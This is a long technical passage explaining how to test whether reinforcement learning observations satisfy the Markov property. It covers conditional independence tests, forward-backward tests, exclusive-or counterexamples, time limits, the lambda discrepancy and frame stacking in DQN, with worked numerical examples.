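To get any power, a test has to exclude some of the conditionally independent distributions. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, list the usual ways of doing so:

- assume a parametric model, meaning a formula with a few unknown numbers
- know the distribution of X given Z, or estimate it accurately
- restrict the shape of the distributions
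- assume that the distributions of X and Y change smoothly with Z.

A smoothness assumption rules out the second camera, whose twentieth decimal place matters as much as its first. Nearby values of Z can then stand in for repeats, so a researcher can sort the data into bins with similar Z and shuffle X within each bin. Narrow bins keep the test's level close to the intended one, but they contain few points, which can reduce its power. Kim and colleagues use about n^(2/5) bins for n data points, which gives 40 bins of 250 for 10,000 points. Chen and colleagues find that, if the distributions are smooth enough, bins of just two points lose only a constant amount of power. In *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) worked out how large a violation must be for a test to detect it under smoothness assumptions.

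Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a camera, but many environments have thresholds. If a game resets the ball to the centre when it crosses a line, a ball just short of the line and a ball just past it have very different next positions. The data cannot show whether smoothness holds either, because the two cameras produce practically the same data and only one is smooth. Shah and Peters conclude that choosing a test requires domain knowledge.

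Knowing the distribution of X given Z also makes a valid test possible, but in reinforcement learning that means knowing how likely each previous observation is, given the current observation and action. That distribution depends on both the environment and the policy that collected the data, and a designer who knew it would have little need for the test.

Shah and Peters propose a less demanding method, which predicts X from Z and Y from Z and checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. It is valid if the predictions improve fast enough with more data. Otherwise, it can report violations that do not exist. For example, suppose Z is standard normal and X and Y each equal Z² plus independent noise of variance 1. X and Y are then conditionally independent given Z. A straight-line prediction from Z captures none of the variation in Z², so that variation remains in both errors, and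 their correlation is 2/3. With a few hundred points, the test would almost certainly reject conditional independence.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors of this kind explain the frequent failures of popular tests better than the contrived distributions in Shah and Peters's proof do. A rejection is therefore unreliable if the test's prediction model is inaccurate.

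### Longer windows leave less data for each case

Suppose again that there are 10 possible observations and 4 actions. A window of 4 observations includes the 3 actions between them, so there are 10⁴ × 4³ = 640,000 possible windows. The number grows with the window, while the amount of data stays the same:

| Window length k | Possible windows | Windows with a current action | Average visits in 1 million steps |
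|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,600 | 625 |
| 3 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 16 |
| 4 | 640,000 | 2,560,000 | 0.4 |

Testing whether a window is long enough requires even more data than these averages suggest. To check a window of 3, the researcher must compare cases that share the same window and action but differ in what came before. The preceding observation and action alone have 40 possible combinations, so the average falls from 16 visits to 0.4 per case. Checking a window of length k takes roughly as much data as estimating the behaviour of a window of length k + 1.

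Actual data are less evenly spread. An agent in a predictable environment may visit only a few hundred of the 640,000 windows, leaving plenty of data on those and none on the rest. Methods that generalise across similar windows can do better than counting, but they rely on the same kind of smoothness assumption as before.

One procedure is to lengthen the observation window until a test no longer rejects the Markov property. It may stop because the window is long enough or because the test has too little data to detect a remaining violation, and the test result is the same in both cases.

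### Dependence can sit in combinations

Even with unlimited data, a researcher can miss a violation by checking earlier observations one at a time. Let each observation consist of two bits, x and y. Every x is a fair coin flip, and the next y is the exclusive-or of the x values one and two steps before the current one:

yₜ₊₁ = xₜ₋₁ ⊕ xₜ₋₂

The exclusive-or is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Someone who knows only the current observation can predict the next y with 50 per cent accuracy. Adding either xₜ₋₁ or xₜ₋₂ does not help, because the other bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. No other single earlier observation helps either. But xₜ₋₁ and xₜ₋₂ together determine the next y exactly. The process has order 3, but a designer who lengthens the window only while each step improves predictions would stop at one observation, because adding a second does not improve them.

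Shi acknowledges that the tests he reviews cannot detect every violation of the Markov property, and they would miss the one in this process. The tests check whether the unpredictable part of one observation is correlated with the unpredictable part of a single earlier observation. In this process any two observations are independent, so with a window of one observation the tests would not reject the Markov property at any sample size, apart from false alarms.

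Testing pairs of earlier observations would solve this case, but the next y could instead depend on whether the sum of five earlier bits is odd, and then any four of them would give no information about y. The last 20 observations contain 190 pairs but 15,504 sets of five. Real environments rarely have dependencies this hard to detect, but milder versions are plausible. For example, a door might open only if the agent has both picked up the key and switched on the power, so knowing about only one of them would be of little use.

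### Rewards and actions in the data

In the two-room problem the observation never changes, so a test that uses only observations detects no violation of the Markov property, even though the agent cannot tell which action will earn a reward.

Shi and colleagues deal with this by including the reward in the next observation, but that changes the input they are testing. Suppose a machine is in a good mode or a bad mode for a whole episode. Its screen is always blank, and the reward is 1 per step in the good mode and 0 in the bad one. The screen and the last reward together are Markov, because the last reward reveals the mode, so they pass the test. An agent that receives only the screen still has a non-Markov input, so the researcher has to test exactly what the agent will receive.

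The data also cover only the situations that the behaviour policy (the policy that collected them) reached. If a violation appears only after a particular sequence of ten actions, a policy that picks among four actions at random will produce that sequence about once in a million attempts. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the velocities from the observations in CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and scored from 0 to 1 how much past observations improve predictions. In this same environment, the score was 0.002 on data from a random policy and 0.421 on data from a trained one. Mysore suggests that the trained policy stays in a narrow range of situations where the velocities matter more.

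A learning agent's policy keeps changing, so a test on data from early in training may not apply to the situations the agent encounters later.

The behaviour policy can also make the data violate the Markov property when the environment satisfies it. Suppose that each day a patient has an even chance of showing a certain sign, and feels well that day if and only if the sign is present, whatever the treatment. A doctor treats the patient if the sign is present or if the patient was treated the day before. The records contain the treatments and how the patient felt, but not the sign. When the doctor treated the patient after an untreated day, the patient always felt well, because the doctor must have seen the sign. After a treated day, the patient felt well only half the time. The past therefore helps predict the reward in these records, but it would not help if an agent chose treatments without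 seeing the sign, because the chance of feeling well would always be one half. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the actions in the data depend only on the current state.

### Other problems that look like missing memory

An agent's performance is not a reliable substitute for testing the Markov property. As Mysore notes, an agent with non-Markov observations looks the same, by the usual measures, as one that struggles because rewards are rare or because its network approximates values badly. Even a deliberate experiment can leave the cause unclear. Mysore added correlated noise to sensors to create a Markov violation, and most agents' returns dropped sharply. But the strongest correlation also gave the noise about five times the variance of uncorrelated noise, so the violation may not account for the whole drop.

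Drifting dynamics can also easily look like memory in a test. Suppose a coin is flipped independently, with a 20 per cent chance of heads in the first half of the data and 80 per cent in the second. Earlier flips do not help predict a flip if one knows which half it belongs to. But in the pooled data, the chance of heads is 76 per cent after two heads in a row and only 50 per cent after tails and then heads. The earlier flips are informative because they are evidence of which half the data came from.

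A longer window would improve predictions here. The coin's bias could be called a hidden state, so the difference between drift and missing memory depends partly on how one describes the system. The difference still matters when choosing a remedy. If a robot's joints wear out over several months, retraining the agent from time to time may work better than giving it a longer window.

Designers often introduce violations of the Markov property through time limits. Training usually runs in episodes, many of which end after a fixed number of steps T. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if the agent does not know how much time is left, states that differ only in the remaining time are aliased. The episode then seems to end at random, with a probability that depends on the agent's own behaviour. For example, the apparent probability of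 the episode ending in the starting state is 1/T per step if the agent stays there for the whole episode, but 0 if it always leaves immediately.

In the simplest example from Pardo and colleagues, the agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it receives a reward of -1 at every later step. The best plan is to stay until the last step and then jump, for a return of 1. If the agent doesn't know how many steps remain, no deterministic policy is better than never jumping, which gives a return of 0. Stacking observations doesn't help until the stack is as long as the episode, because a shorter stack contains only A's at both the last step and the one before it. Adding the remaining time to the input solves the problem, and Pardo and colleagues found that it clearly improved performance on several simulated robot tasks.

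In other tasks, the time limit is only a training convenience and the agent should learn to act indefinitely. The learner should then not treat the cut-off as a real ending, after which there are no more rewards. If an agent earns 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the true value of each state is 100. If episodes stop after 200 steps and the learner treats this as the end, one update in 200 has a target of 1 instead of 100, and the estimate settles at about 67. The learner can avoid this error by bootstrapping from the last state when time runs out. With this change, Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

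An agent without a clock can still do reasonably well. Pardo and colleagues mention that it may rarely reach the time limit, or that something it observes, such as the distance it has travelled, may indicate the time.

### When the full state is available

A designer can verify the Markov property in one case, when a simulator's code exposes its full state. The designer can read the code and check that it computes the next state and reward from only the current state, the action and fresh random numbers. If it does, the property holds by construction for every lag and every history, including histories that no policy has visited. This is how Shi and colleagues knew that their simulation of the tiger problem was Markov once they added the tiger's location to the observation. Their test rejected the property there only about as often as its significance level allowed.

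A check of the Markov property has to cover everything that affects the outcome, including code outside the physics. In the robot simulations used by Pardo and colleagues, a separate software wrapper enforces the time limits. The wrapper's step counter is not part of the positions and velocities that describe the robot, so even a complete physical description is not a Markov state if reaching the limit counts as a real ending.

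A simulator is also useful when the agent will receive less than the full state. The designer can set the simulator to two different states that produce the same input, take the same action in each, and compare the results, repeating this as often as necessary. Because the designer can repeat the same continuous value, this avoids the difficulty behind the Shah–Peters theorem. If the simulator has few enough states, the designer can compare every such pair and settle whether that input is Markov. The answer applies only to the simulator, since a real robot may have delays, wear or sensor faults that the simulator leaves out.

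## Statistical tests and scores for detecting violations

Without a simulator to inspect, a designer has to look for violations in recorded data. No method can find all of them, so each tests for a particular sign that the past still matters. Most check whether older observations help predict new ones. The lambda discrepancy instead checks whether two ways of estimating the same value disagree.

### Multiplying two prediction errors

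Shi and colleagues designed the first statistical test of the Markov property for reinforcement learning. It uses recorded episodes and either rejects the property or does not. For two observations at least two steps apart, a forward prediction estimates the later one from the observation and action just before it. A backward prediction estimates the earlier observation and its action from the pair just after them. If the Markov property holds, the forward error is random and unrelated to earlier events, so the product of the two errors averages zero.

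Suppose the camera records only the position of the ball on its track, and the ball passes position 5 equally often in each direction. The best forward and backward predictions are then both 5. A ball moving right was at 4 and will be at 6, so the forward error is +1 and the backward error is −1. Both signs reverse for a ball moving left, so the product of the two errors is always −1, which reveals a violation. If the camera also recorded velocity, the forward prediction would be exact and the product would be 0.

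Raw errors reveal only some kinds of dependence. Suppose the next reading is 1 or −1 at random if a switch was off two steps ago, and 2 or −2 at random if it was on. The average reading is 0 either way, so the reading and the switch are uncorrelated. Shi and colleagues therefore replace each reading x with cos(μx) and sin(μx), where μ is a random frequency. At μ = π, the cosine is −1 for readings of 1 or −1 and +1 for readings of 2 or −2, so it shows whether the switch was on. The averages of these waves at all frequencies form a distribution's characteristic function, which determines the distribution completely. With enough frequencies, the test can detect differences in spread and shape as well as in averages.

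The test has to learn both predictions from data, so they will be slightly wrong. Multiplying their errors reduces the effect of these inaccuracies. If either prediction is exactly right, the product averages zero however inaccurate the other is, a property called double robustness. If both predictions are off by 0.1, the average product is off by only about 0.01, which is roughly the size of its random variation with 10,000 data points. The theory therefore requires the error of each prediction to shrink faster than N^(−1/4), where N is the number of data points. That threshold is 0.1 when N is 10,000.

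Chen and Hong's 2012 test for time series uses the same waves but only the forward prediction. It multiplies the forward error by the earlier observation's deviation from its overall average. A prediction error of 0.1 can then bias the result by about 0.1, ten times the random variation, and the test may detect violations that do not exist. Chen and Hong reduce the bias by basing each prediction only on very similar past cases, which makes the predictions noisier. With many variables, few past cases are similar, and *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* attributes false alarms and low power to this problem. A window of several observations multiplies the number of variables, so the problem is severe for the inputs a designer wants to test.

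Shah and Peters' test also multiplies two prediction errors. According to Shi, it uses raw values instead of waves, which reduces its power, and it does not address the Markov property. The forward-backward test uses that property to keep its predictions simple. To compare observations ten steps apart, a general test of conditional independence would have to condition on everything in between, but if the Markov property holds, the adjacent observation and action are enough.

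### From 1,800 averages to one decision

A flexible prediction model partly memorizes its training data, so its errors on those data are too small. Shi and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting. They divide the episodes into three groups, train the predictions on two and compute the errors on the third, then rotate the groups and average the results. They use random forests for the predictions, which average the outputs of many decision trees.

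In the experiments, the test uses 100 random pairs of frequencies and nine gaps, from 2 to 10 steps. Each combination gives a cosine-like average and a sine-like average, so there are 100 × 9 × 2 = 1,800 averages. Each average is multiplied by the square root of the number of terms in it, and the test statistic is the largest absolute value among the results.

Even if the Markov property held, about 90 of the 1,800 averages would exceed the usual 5 per cent threshold for a single number by chance, so the maximum needs a higher cut-off. To set it, Shi and colleagues estimate from the data how the averages vary together, repeatedly simulate normally distributed random numbers that vary together in the same way, and record the maximum each time. The test rejects the Markov property if the real maximum exceeds a cut-off that the simulated ones seldom reach.

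The probability that the test falsely rejects the Markov property provably approaches the chosen significance level as either the number of episodes or their length grows. The proof assumes that the predictions are accurate, that the behaviour policy chose actions from the current state alone, and that, in long episodes, the influence of the starting state fades quickly. The result does not guarantee that the test will detect a given violation.

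*Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* presents a later version of the test that replaces the random forests with mixture density networks. These neural networks output a whole distribution as a blend of several bell curves, and the test draws samples from that distribution to estimate the waves' averages. In the paper's time series simulations, the 2020 test too often rejected the Markov property for processes that had it. Shi, who worked on both tests, considers the later version's results more reliable.

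### Choosing the window by repeated tests

To choose a window length, Shi and colleagues lengthen the window until the test no longer rejects the Markov property. If the test rejects it at every length up to a limit, they conclude that the environment is a POMDP with no usable finite order.

The original paper applied this procedure to eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes, divided into one-hour steps. Each observation is the average blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise intensity. The action is the insulin dose, and the reward is 0 when glucose is in the normal range and negative otherwise. The p-values for windows of one to four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. A p-value is the probability of a statistic at least this large if the Markov property holds for that window. At the 1 per cent level, the procedure stops at four hours.

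Shi's survey gives results from both versions of the test for windows up to ten hours, along with the estimated return of a policy trained with each window. Its p-values for the 2020 test differ slightly from the original ones, which is unsurprising because the test draws its frequencies at random.

| Window (hours) | p-value, 2020 test | p-value, later version | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
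| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.82 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −57.53 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | −63.77 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.240 | −52.57 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.243 | −56.23 |
| 6 | 0.092 | 0.421 | −60.05 |
| 7 | 0.066 | 0.436 | −63.70 |
| 8 | 0.069 | 0.485 | −54.85 |
| 9 | 0.091 | 0.360 | −65.08 |
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.338 | −59.59 |

Both versions of the test select a four-hour window at a significance level of 5 per cent, and that window also has the highest return. Shi takes this as evidence that the test improves learning. But the selected window depends heavily on the significance level. At 10 per cent, the 2020 version rejects every window up to nine hours and selects ten. At 1 per cent, the later version selects three hours or less.

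The returns do not settle the question either. The four-hour policy's estimated return is only 2.3 higher than the eight-hour policy's, while adding one hour to the eight-hour window changes the estimate by 10. With six patients, differences of this size may well be noise. The estimates also come from a method that bootstraps, so they could be wrong for the short windows that the test rejected. A one-hour window is clearly much worse than a window of two or more hours.

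The patients also chose their own insulin doses, probably using information that the records lack, such as what they planned to eat. Such choices can make the past look informative when it would not be for an agent, as in the earlier example of the doctor who treats patients by an unrecorded sign. The test assumes that this does not happen, so some of its rejections may reflect the patients' behavior rather than how glucose changes.

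Simulated data provide a better check because the true order is known. Shi and colleagues fitted the diabetes records with a linear model in which glucose depends on the previous four hours, then used it to simulate groups of 10, 15 or 20 patients, with 500 simulations for each group size. For windows of four hours or more, the test rejected the Markov property about as often as its significance level allows. For shorter windows, it rejected more often as the number of patients grew. In almost all cases, policies trained with the selected window did at least about as well as those trained with any fixed window from one to ten hours.

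The procedure is less reliable for environments that have no finite order. In the tiger problem with at least 100 episodes, the test rejected windows of up to seven observations nearly every time, but its power fell as the window grew. The procedure classifies an environment as a POMDP only if every test rejects. If ten tests were independent and each rejected 90 per cent of the time, all ten would reject only 35 per cent of the time. The real tests share data, so their figure would be higher, but a single failure to reject is still enough for the procedure to report a finite order that does not exist.

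Ye, Zhu and Zhu (2024) point out in *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* that a test at the 5 per cent level rejects the true order 5 per cent of the time, however large the sample. The procedure then moves on to a longer window than necessary. This error is usually less harmful than stopping too early, because an agent with a slightly long window still has a Markov state.

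*Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (2025) applies the later version of the test to drivers' trajectories. It treats any p-value above the significance level as showing that the Markov property holds, but failing to reject that null hypothesis cannot confirm it.

### The exclusive-or case

The forward-backward test can also stop too early with unlimited data. In the exclusive-or process described earlier, every x is a fair coin flip, and each y is the exclusive-or of the x values two and three steps before it. Call these the nearer and the farther bit. With a window of one observation, the best forward prediction of y is always 0.5, and the best backward prediction of the farther bit is also 0.5. The four equally likely cases are:

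| Nearer bit | Farther bit | y | Forward error | Backward error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |

The products average exactly zero. The same is true of all 1,800 averages of waves because any two whole observations in this process are independent. The procedure therefore stops at a window of one unless there is a false alarm.

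In the table, y equals the farther bit when the nearer bit is 0 and its opposite when the nearer bit is 1. These two relationships are equally strong and opposite, so they cancel in the average. Ye and colleagues avoid this by measuring the dependence separately for each possible value of the observations in between and squaring it before averaging. Here the square is 0.25² in both cases, so nothing cancels.

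Their procedure computes this measure for every window length up to a limit and divides each value by the one before. Suppose the measure is 0.2 for a window of one, 0.1 for two and 0 for three and four. The ratio is 0.5 at a length of two and 0 at three, but at four it is 0/0. Adding a small constant, say 0.001, to every value turns the last two ratios into about 0.01 and exactly 1. The true order is the length at which the ratio drops close to zero before jumping to 1, which is three in this example. Ye and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true order as data accumulate, provided that the order is finite. The drawback is that the predictions have to use all the observations in between, which is harder with limited data. Shi expects forward-backward tests to have more power in most practical cases.

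A less demanding remedy is to keep testing larger windows after one passes. With a window of two, the forward-backward test compares whole stacks, and an earlier stack contains both the nearer and farther bits. The waves of that stack can depend on the combination of the two bits, so the average product is no longer zero. With enough data, a window of one would pass, two would fail and three would pass, which would show the designer that the first pass was misleading.

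When there are only a few possible observations, a researcher can tabulate the probabilities of moving between them in one step as a matrix T. In a Markov chain, the two-step probabilities must equal T multiplied by itself, which follows from the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies this check to sequences of states inferred from the behaviour of language models. It also compares models of order 1 and order 2 using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters.

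The exclusive-or process has four possible observations, and every one-step probability is 1/4. Each entry of T × T is therefore 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, which is also the true two-step probability, so the process satisfies the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. One extra observation does not improve prediction, so the order-2 model fits no better than the order-1 model, and it has 48 parameters instead of 12. The criterion would choose order 1, although the true order is 3.

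### A score for how much the past helps

A test says whether a violation is detectable, but not how large it is. With enough data, even a harmless violation gives a tiny p-value. Mysore's Markov Violation Score measures size instead, as the share of prediction error that older observations remove. Its computation has two stages:

1. A random forest predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. What it fails to predict is the residual.
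2. Two linear models predict the residual. One uses the current observation and action, and the other also uses the two previous observations and actions.

Both linear models use ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. Mysore trains them on the first 70 per cent of the data and measures their squared errors on the rest. The score is the fraction by which the second model's error is lower than the first's. If including the past makes predictions worse, the score is 0.

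The forest is needed because nonlinear dynamics can look like memory when only a linear model is used. In the pendulum task, for example, the next position depends on the current one through sines and cosines. A linear model predicts this poorly, so older observations could improve its predictions even though the state is Markov. But the second stage is linear, and no weighted sum of two bits is correlated with their exclusive-or. The score is therefore zero on the exclusive-or process, even though its inputs include both bits that determine the next y. The score also has no proven false-alarm rate.

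To see whether the score tracks the size of a violation, Mysore added noise to the observations of trained agents. The noise at each step was α times the previous step's noise plus a fresh random number, so a higher α makes the noise more persistent. The experiment covered 16 combinations of six simulated control tasks and three learning algorithms. As α increased, the score rose in 7 combinations, fell in 8, and showed no trend in one. The clearest increase was in HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17 measurements per observation, where the rank correlation between α and the score reached 0.78.

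Mysore attributes the eight inverted results to the forest. In simple tasks, a trained agent's movements are so regular that noise stands out. The forest can then learn the noise pattern as well as the dynamics, which leaves nothing in the residuals for the second stage to detect. This explanation is plausible but cannot be complete, because Mysore's purely linear score, which uses no forest, also tended to fall as α rose in all eight combinations.

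The violation itself may also have become smaller. Suppose the clean signal has a variance of 1 and each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random term. Suppose the added noise follows the same kind of rule, with coefficient α and a new random term of variance 1 at each step. Using the previous observation as well as the current one to predict the next reduces the squared error of the best linear prediction by 6.4 per cent if α = 0, by 0.5 per cent if α = 0.5, and not at all if α = 0.9. In the last case the signal and noise have the same coefficient, so their sum follows the same rule and the noisy observation is Markov again. More persistent noise can therefore make an observation more nearly Markov, so a score that falls as α rises may be correct.

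The experiment on rewards has a related weakness. Agents trained with noise had significantly lower returns at α = 0.9 than at α = 0 in 13 of the 16 combinations. In the worst case, the return on HalfCheetah fell from 8,920 to −42. But noise at α = 0.9 also has about five times the variance, and large noise lowers returns even when it is independent over time. In *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore (2025) added independent noise to the observations in CartPole. Returns fell sharply, while an earlier version of the score, based on linear correlations between observations at least two steps apart, hardly changed.

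Removing measurements is a cleaner test because it adds no noise. In the 2026 experiment, Mysore replaced the two velocities in CartPole with zeros and trained one kind of agent on the current observation only and another on the current and previous two observations. The maximum return is 500.

| Observation | Score, random policy | Score, trained policy | Return without history | Return with history |
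|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.000 | 0.000 | 500 | 500 |
| Velocities hidden | 0.002 | 0.421 | 43 | 500 |

Adding history whenever the score is clearly above zero would give the right choice in both cases, but only if the score is computed on data from a trained policy. A designer who scored data from a random policy before training would have seen 0.002 and chosen the agent that earns 43. A designer who has to train an agent anyway can get the same answer without a score by training a second one with history and comparing their returns. The experiment is also an easy case for a short window, because two positions are enough to work out a velocity, so it provides little evidence about violations that depend on events further back.

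### Comparing two estimates of the same value

Methods that predict observations can report violations that do not affect reward, and they find nothing when the observation never changes. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, instead measure the violation's effect on value estimates. Their method works because bootstrapping assumes the Markov property and averaging complete returns does not.

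The TD(λ) algorithms lie between these extremes. Their target is a weighted average of returns that use one real reward before bootstrapping, two real rewards, and so on, with weights 1 − λ, (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on. With λ = 0.5, the return with one real reward gets half the weight and the return with two gets a quarter. With λ = 0, the algorithm bootstraps after every step, and with λ = 1 it never does. In an MDP, all values of λ converge to the same estimates. The lambda discrepancy is the size of the difference between the converged estimates for two values of λ, usually averaged over the observations and actions in the data.

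In the problem with two identical-looking rooms, A leads to room 2 and pays +1 in room 1 and −1 in room 2, while B does the opposite. As calculated earlier, under a policy that chooses A 80 per cent of the time, A pays −0.6 on average and B pays 0.6. The discount is again 0.9, and the average reward per step is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.36. TD(0) gives the single observation a value of −0.36/(1 − 0.9) = −3.6, and therefore

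Q(A) = −0.6 + 0.9 × (−3.6) = −3.84

Q(B) = 0.6 + 0.9 × (−3.6) = −2.64

Complete returns take into account which room comes next. Under this policy, room 1 is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × (−3.6) = −2.64 and room 2 is worth −0.6 + 0.9 × (−3.6) = −3.84. Since A leads to room 2 and B to room 1,

Q(A) = −0.6 + 0.9 × (−3.84) = −4.06

Q(B) = 0.6 + 0.9 × (−2.64) = −1.78

TD(0) overestimates A by 0.22 and underestimates B by 0.86. The root mean square of these differences, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, is 0.43. If the agent's input were its last action, which is a Markov state for this problem, the discrepancy would be zero.

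For other policies, let d be the probability of A minus the probability of B. TD(0) overestimates A by 0.9d(1 − d) and underestimates B by 0.9d(1 + d). The discrepancy is then 0.9 × |d| × √(1 − d²):

| Share of A | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.43 |
| 95% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.18 |

The discrepancy vanishes when the policy chooses A exactly half the time, because both rooms then have the same value. Allen and colleagues proved that such cases are exceptional. For a given POMDP and two different values of λ, if any memoryless policy has a non-zero discrepancy, then a randomly chosen one does with probability 1. The proof relies on the differences between the estimates being smooth functions of the policy's probabilities, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere. In the two rooms, these functions are non-zero polynomials in d, which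 can be zero at only a few points.

The theorem guarantees a non-zero discrepancy, but not one large enough to measure. When the policy chooses one action 51 per cent of the time, the discrepancy is 0.02, which random variation in the returns could easily hide. It is zero when the policy chooses each action half the time, which is the best a memoryless agent can do in these rooms. An agent that had learned this policy would therefore find no discrepancy, even though it would earn 10 less than an agent that remembered its last action. The size of the discrepancy is thus a poor guide to how much an agent would gain from memory. A designer can reduce the risk of missing a violation by measuring several policies.

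Allen and colleagues also proved that the discrepancy is zero for every policy when each observation comes from only one hidden state. The converse is false, which is sometimes an advantage. In Majeed and Hutter's four-state example, the input is not Markov, but bootstrapping and complete returns both give the correct values, so the discrepancy is zero. With enough data, a test of the Markov property would reject this input, even though the agent loses nothing by using it.

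Other exceptions are harmful. In Parity Check, an environment from Allen and colleagues, the agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and then chooses up or down. Up is correct only if the colours match, red with pink or blue with cyan. This is the exclusive-or pattern again, now in the rewards. Neither colour alone gives any information about the right choice, so every observation has an expected return of zero under every memoryless policy. The discrepancy is therefore zero too, although an agent with memory could choose correctly every time. Giving the agent one bit of memory with random update rules almost always produced a discrepancy, because the bit usually kept some trace of the first colour. Allen and colleagues found that such environments are rare and that small changes to them also make the discrepancy non-zero.

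The discrepancy can also serve as a training signal. On a set of small standard POMDPs, Allen and colleagues calculated the discrepancy exactly from each problem's full description, including its hidden states. They adjusted a memory function to reduce it, and policies trained with this memory did better than memoryless ones. For larger problems, they trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary from step to step, to produce two value estimates with different λ. They added the squared difference between the estimates to the training loss. Across 30 runs in each of four environments, including versions of Battleship and Pac-Man with limited information, this agent learned faster and ended with higher returns than the same network without the extra term. In the largest version of RockSample, where a rover has to find valuable rocks with an unreliable sensor, agents trained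 without the extra term learned to leave immediately for a reward of 10 and never improved.

These results show that reducing the discrepancy helps an agent learn what to remember. They are weaker evidence that the discrepancy works as a diagnostic tool, because the theorems apply only to converged estimates and the networks were still learning.

Allen and colleagues found that the best pairs of λ values had one close to 0 and the other close to 1. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, a surprising reward 50 steps later has only 0.95⁵⁰, or 8 per cent, of the weight it would have in a complete return, so comparing λ = 0 with λ = 0.95 would largely miss a dependence of that length. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) similarly finds that, in training, the same λ can be safe in one environment and harmful in another, depending on how long the environment's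 memory is compared with the stretch of real rewards the learner uses.

A discrepancy can also come from the network instead of the input. Suppose an agent can see which room it is in, but its network is too crude to distinguish the two rooms and gives both the same values. Its estimates will be the same as those calculated above, with the same discrepancy of 0.43. Adding the last action to its input might not help, because the network already fails to use the information it has.

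## How observation stacking builds a state

The usual remedy for a non-Markov observation is to give the agent its last k observations as a single input. Whether this input is a Markov state depends on the environment and on what else the stack includes, especially the agent's own actions.

### The buffer

Stacking uses a first-in, first-out buffer with k slots. In each episode, the program does the following:

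1. Put the first observation in the newest slot and fill the other k − 1 slots with padding.
2. Pass the whole buffer to the agent as its state Sₜ, and let the agent choose an action Aₜ.
3. When the reward and the next observation arrive, drop the oldest entry and add the new one. The buffer now holds Sₜ₊₁.
4. Update the value estimates, then return to step 2. When the episode ends, clear the buffer.

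The Q-learning update is the same as before, with the stacks Sₜ and Sₜ₊₁ in place of the states s and s′.

If k = 3 and the camera on the ball's track gives the readings 4, 5, 6 and 7, the agent moves from state (4, 5, 6) to state (5, 6, 7). The algorithm treats these as separate states, although they share two readings.

The choice of padding can create aliasing. Gymnasium, a library of reinforcement learning environments, repeats the first observation by default, but can also pad with zeros or a value the designer picks. Suppose k = 2 and the ball starts at 5. Repeating the first reading gives (5, 5), which looks like a ball standing still. Padding with zeros gives (0, 5), which looks like a ball that moved five metres in one step. The agent can learn that (0, 5) marks a start if no ball ever moves that fast, but it cannot tell whether (5, 5) comes from padding or from a ball at rest. A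 padding value that never occurs as a reading avoids both problems.

Clearing the buffer between episodes matters for a similar reason. If the last reading of the old episode was 9, an uncleared buffer would start the new one with (9, 5), which would look like a ball moving left at four metres per step. When an episode ends, Stable-Baselines3, a library of learning algorithms, saves a copy of the final stack and then sets the buffer to zero. It saves the copy so that the learner can bootstrap from it if a time limit cut the episode off.

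### The Atari pipeline

Stacking became popular through the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari 2600 video games from screen images. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven games with the same network and almost the same settings. DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

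The games produce 60 colour images a second, each of 210 × 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues turned them into an input for the network as follows:

- The agent sees every fourth frame and chooses an action there. The game repeats that action on the frames in between.
- The program converts each frame that the agent sees to grey, shrinks it to 110 × 84 pixels and crops it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area.
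- It stacks the last four of these squares, giving an input of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers.

The network's first layer has 16 filters, each applied to 8 × 8 pixel patches across all four frames. A filter can therefore compute a weighted sum of the same patch at four different times. If its weights are positive for the newest frame and negative for the one before, it responds to changes between the two, such as a moving ball.

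Running the game takes much less computation than choosing an action, so skipping frames lets the agent play roughly four times as many games in the same computing time. But skipping can hide objects that blink. If a game draws an object only on odd-numbered frames, an agent that sees frames 4, 8, 12 and 16 never sees it, however many frames it stacks. In Space Invaders, a skip of four made the blinking lasers invisible to the agent, so Mnih and colleagues used a skip of three for that game. The 2015 version of DQN solved the problem more generally by merging each frame with the one before it, keeping the larger of the two values for every pixel.

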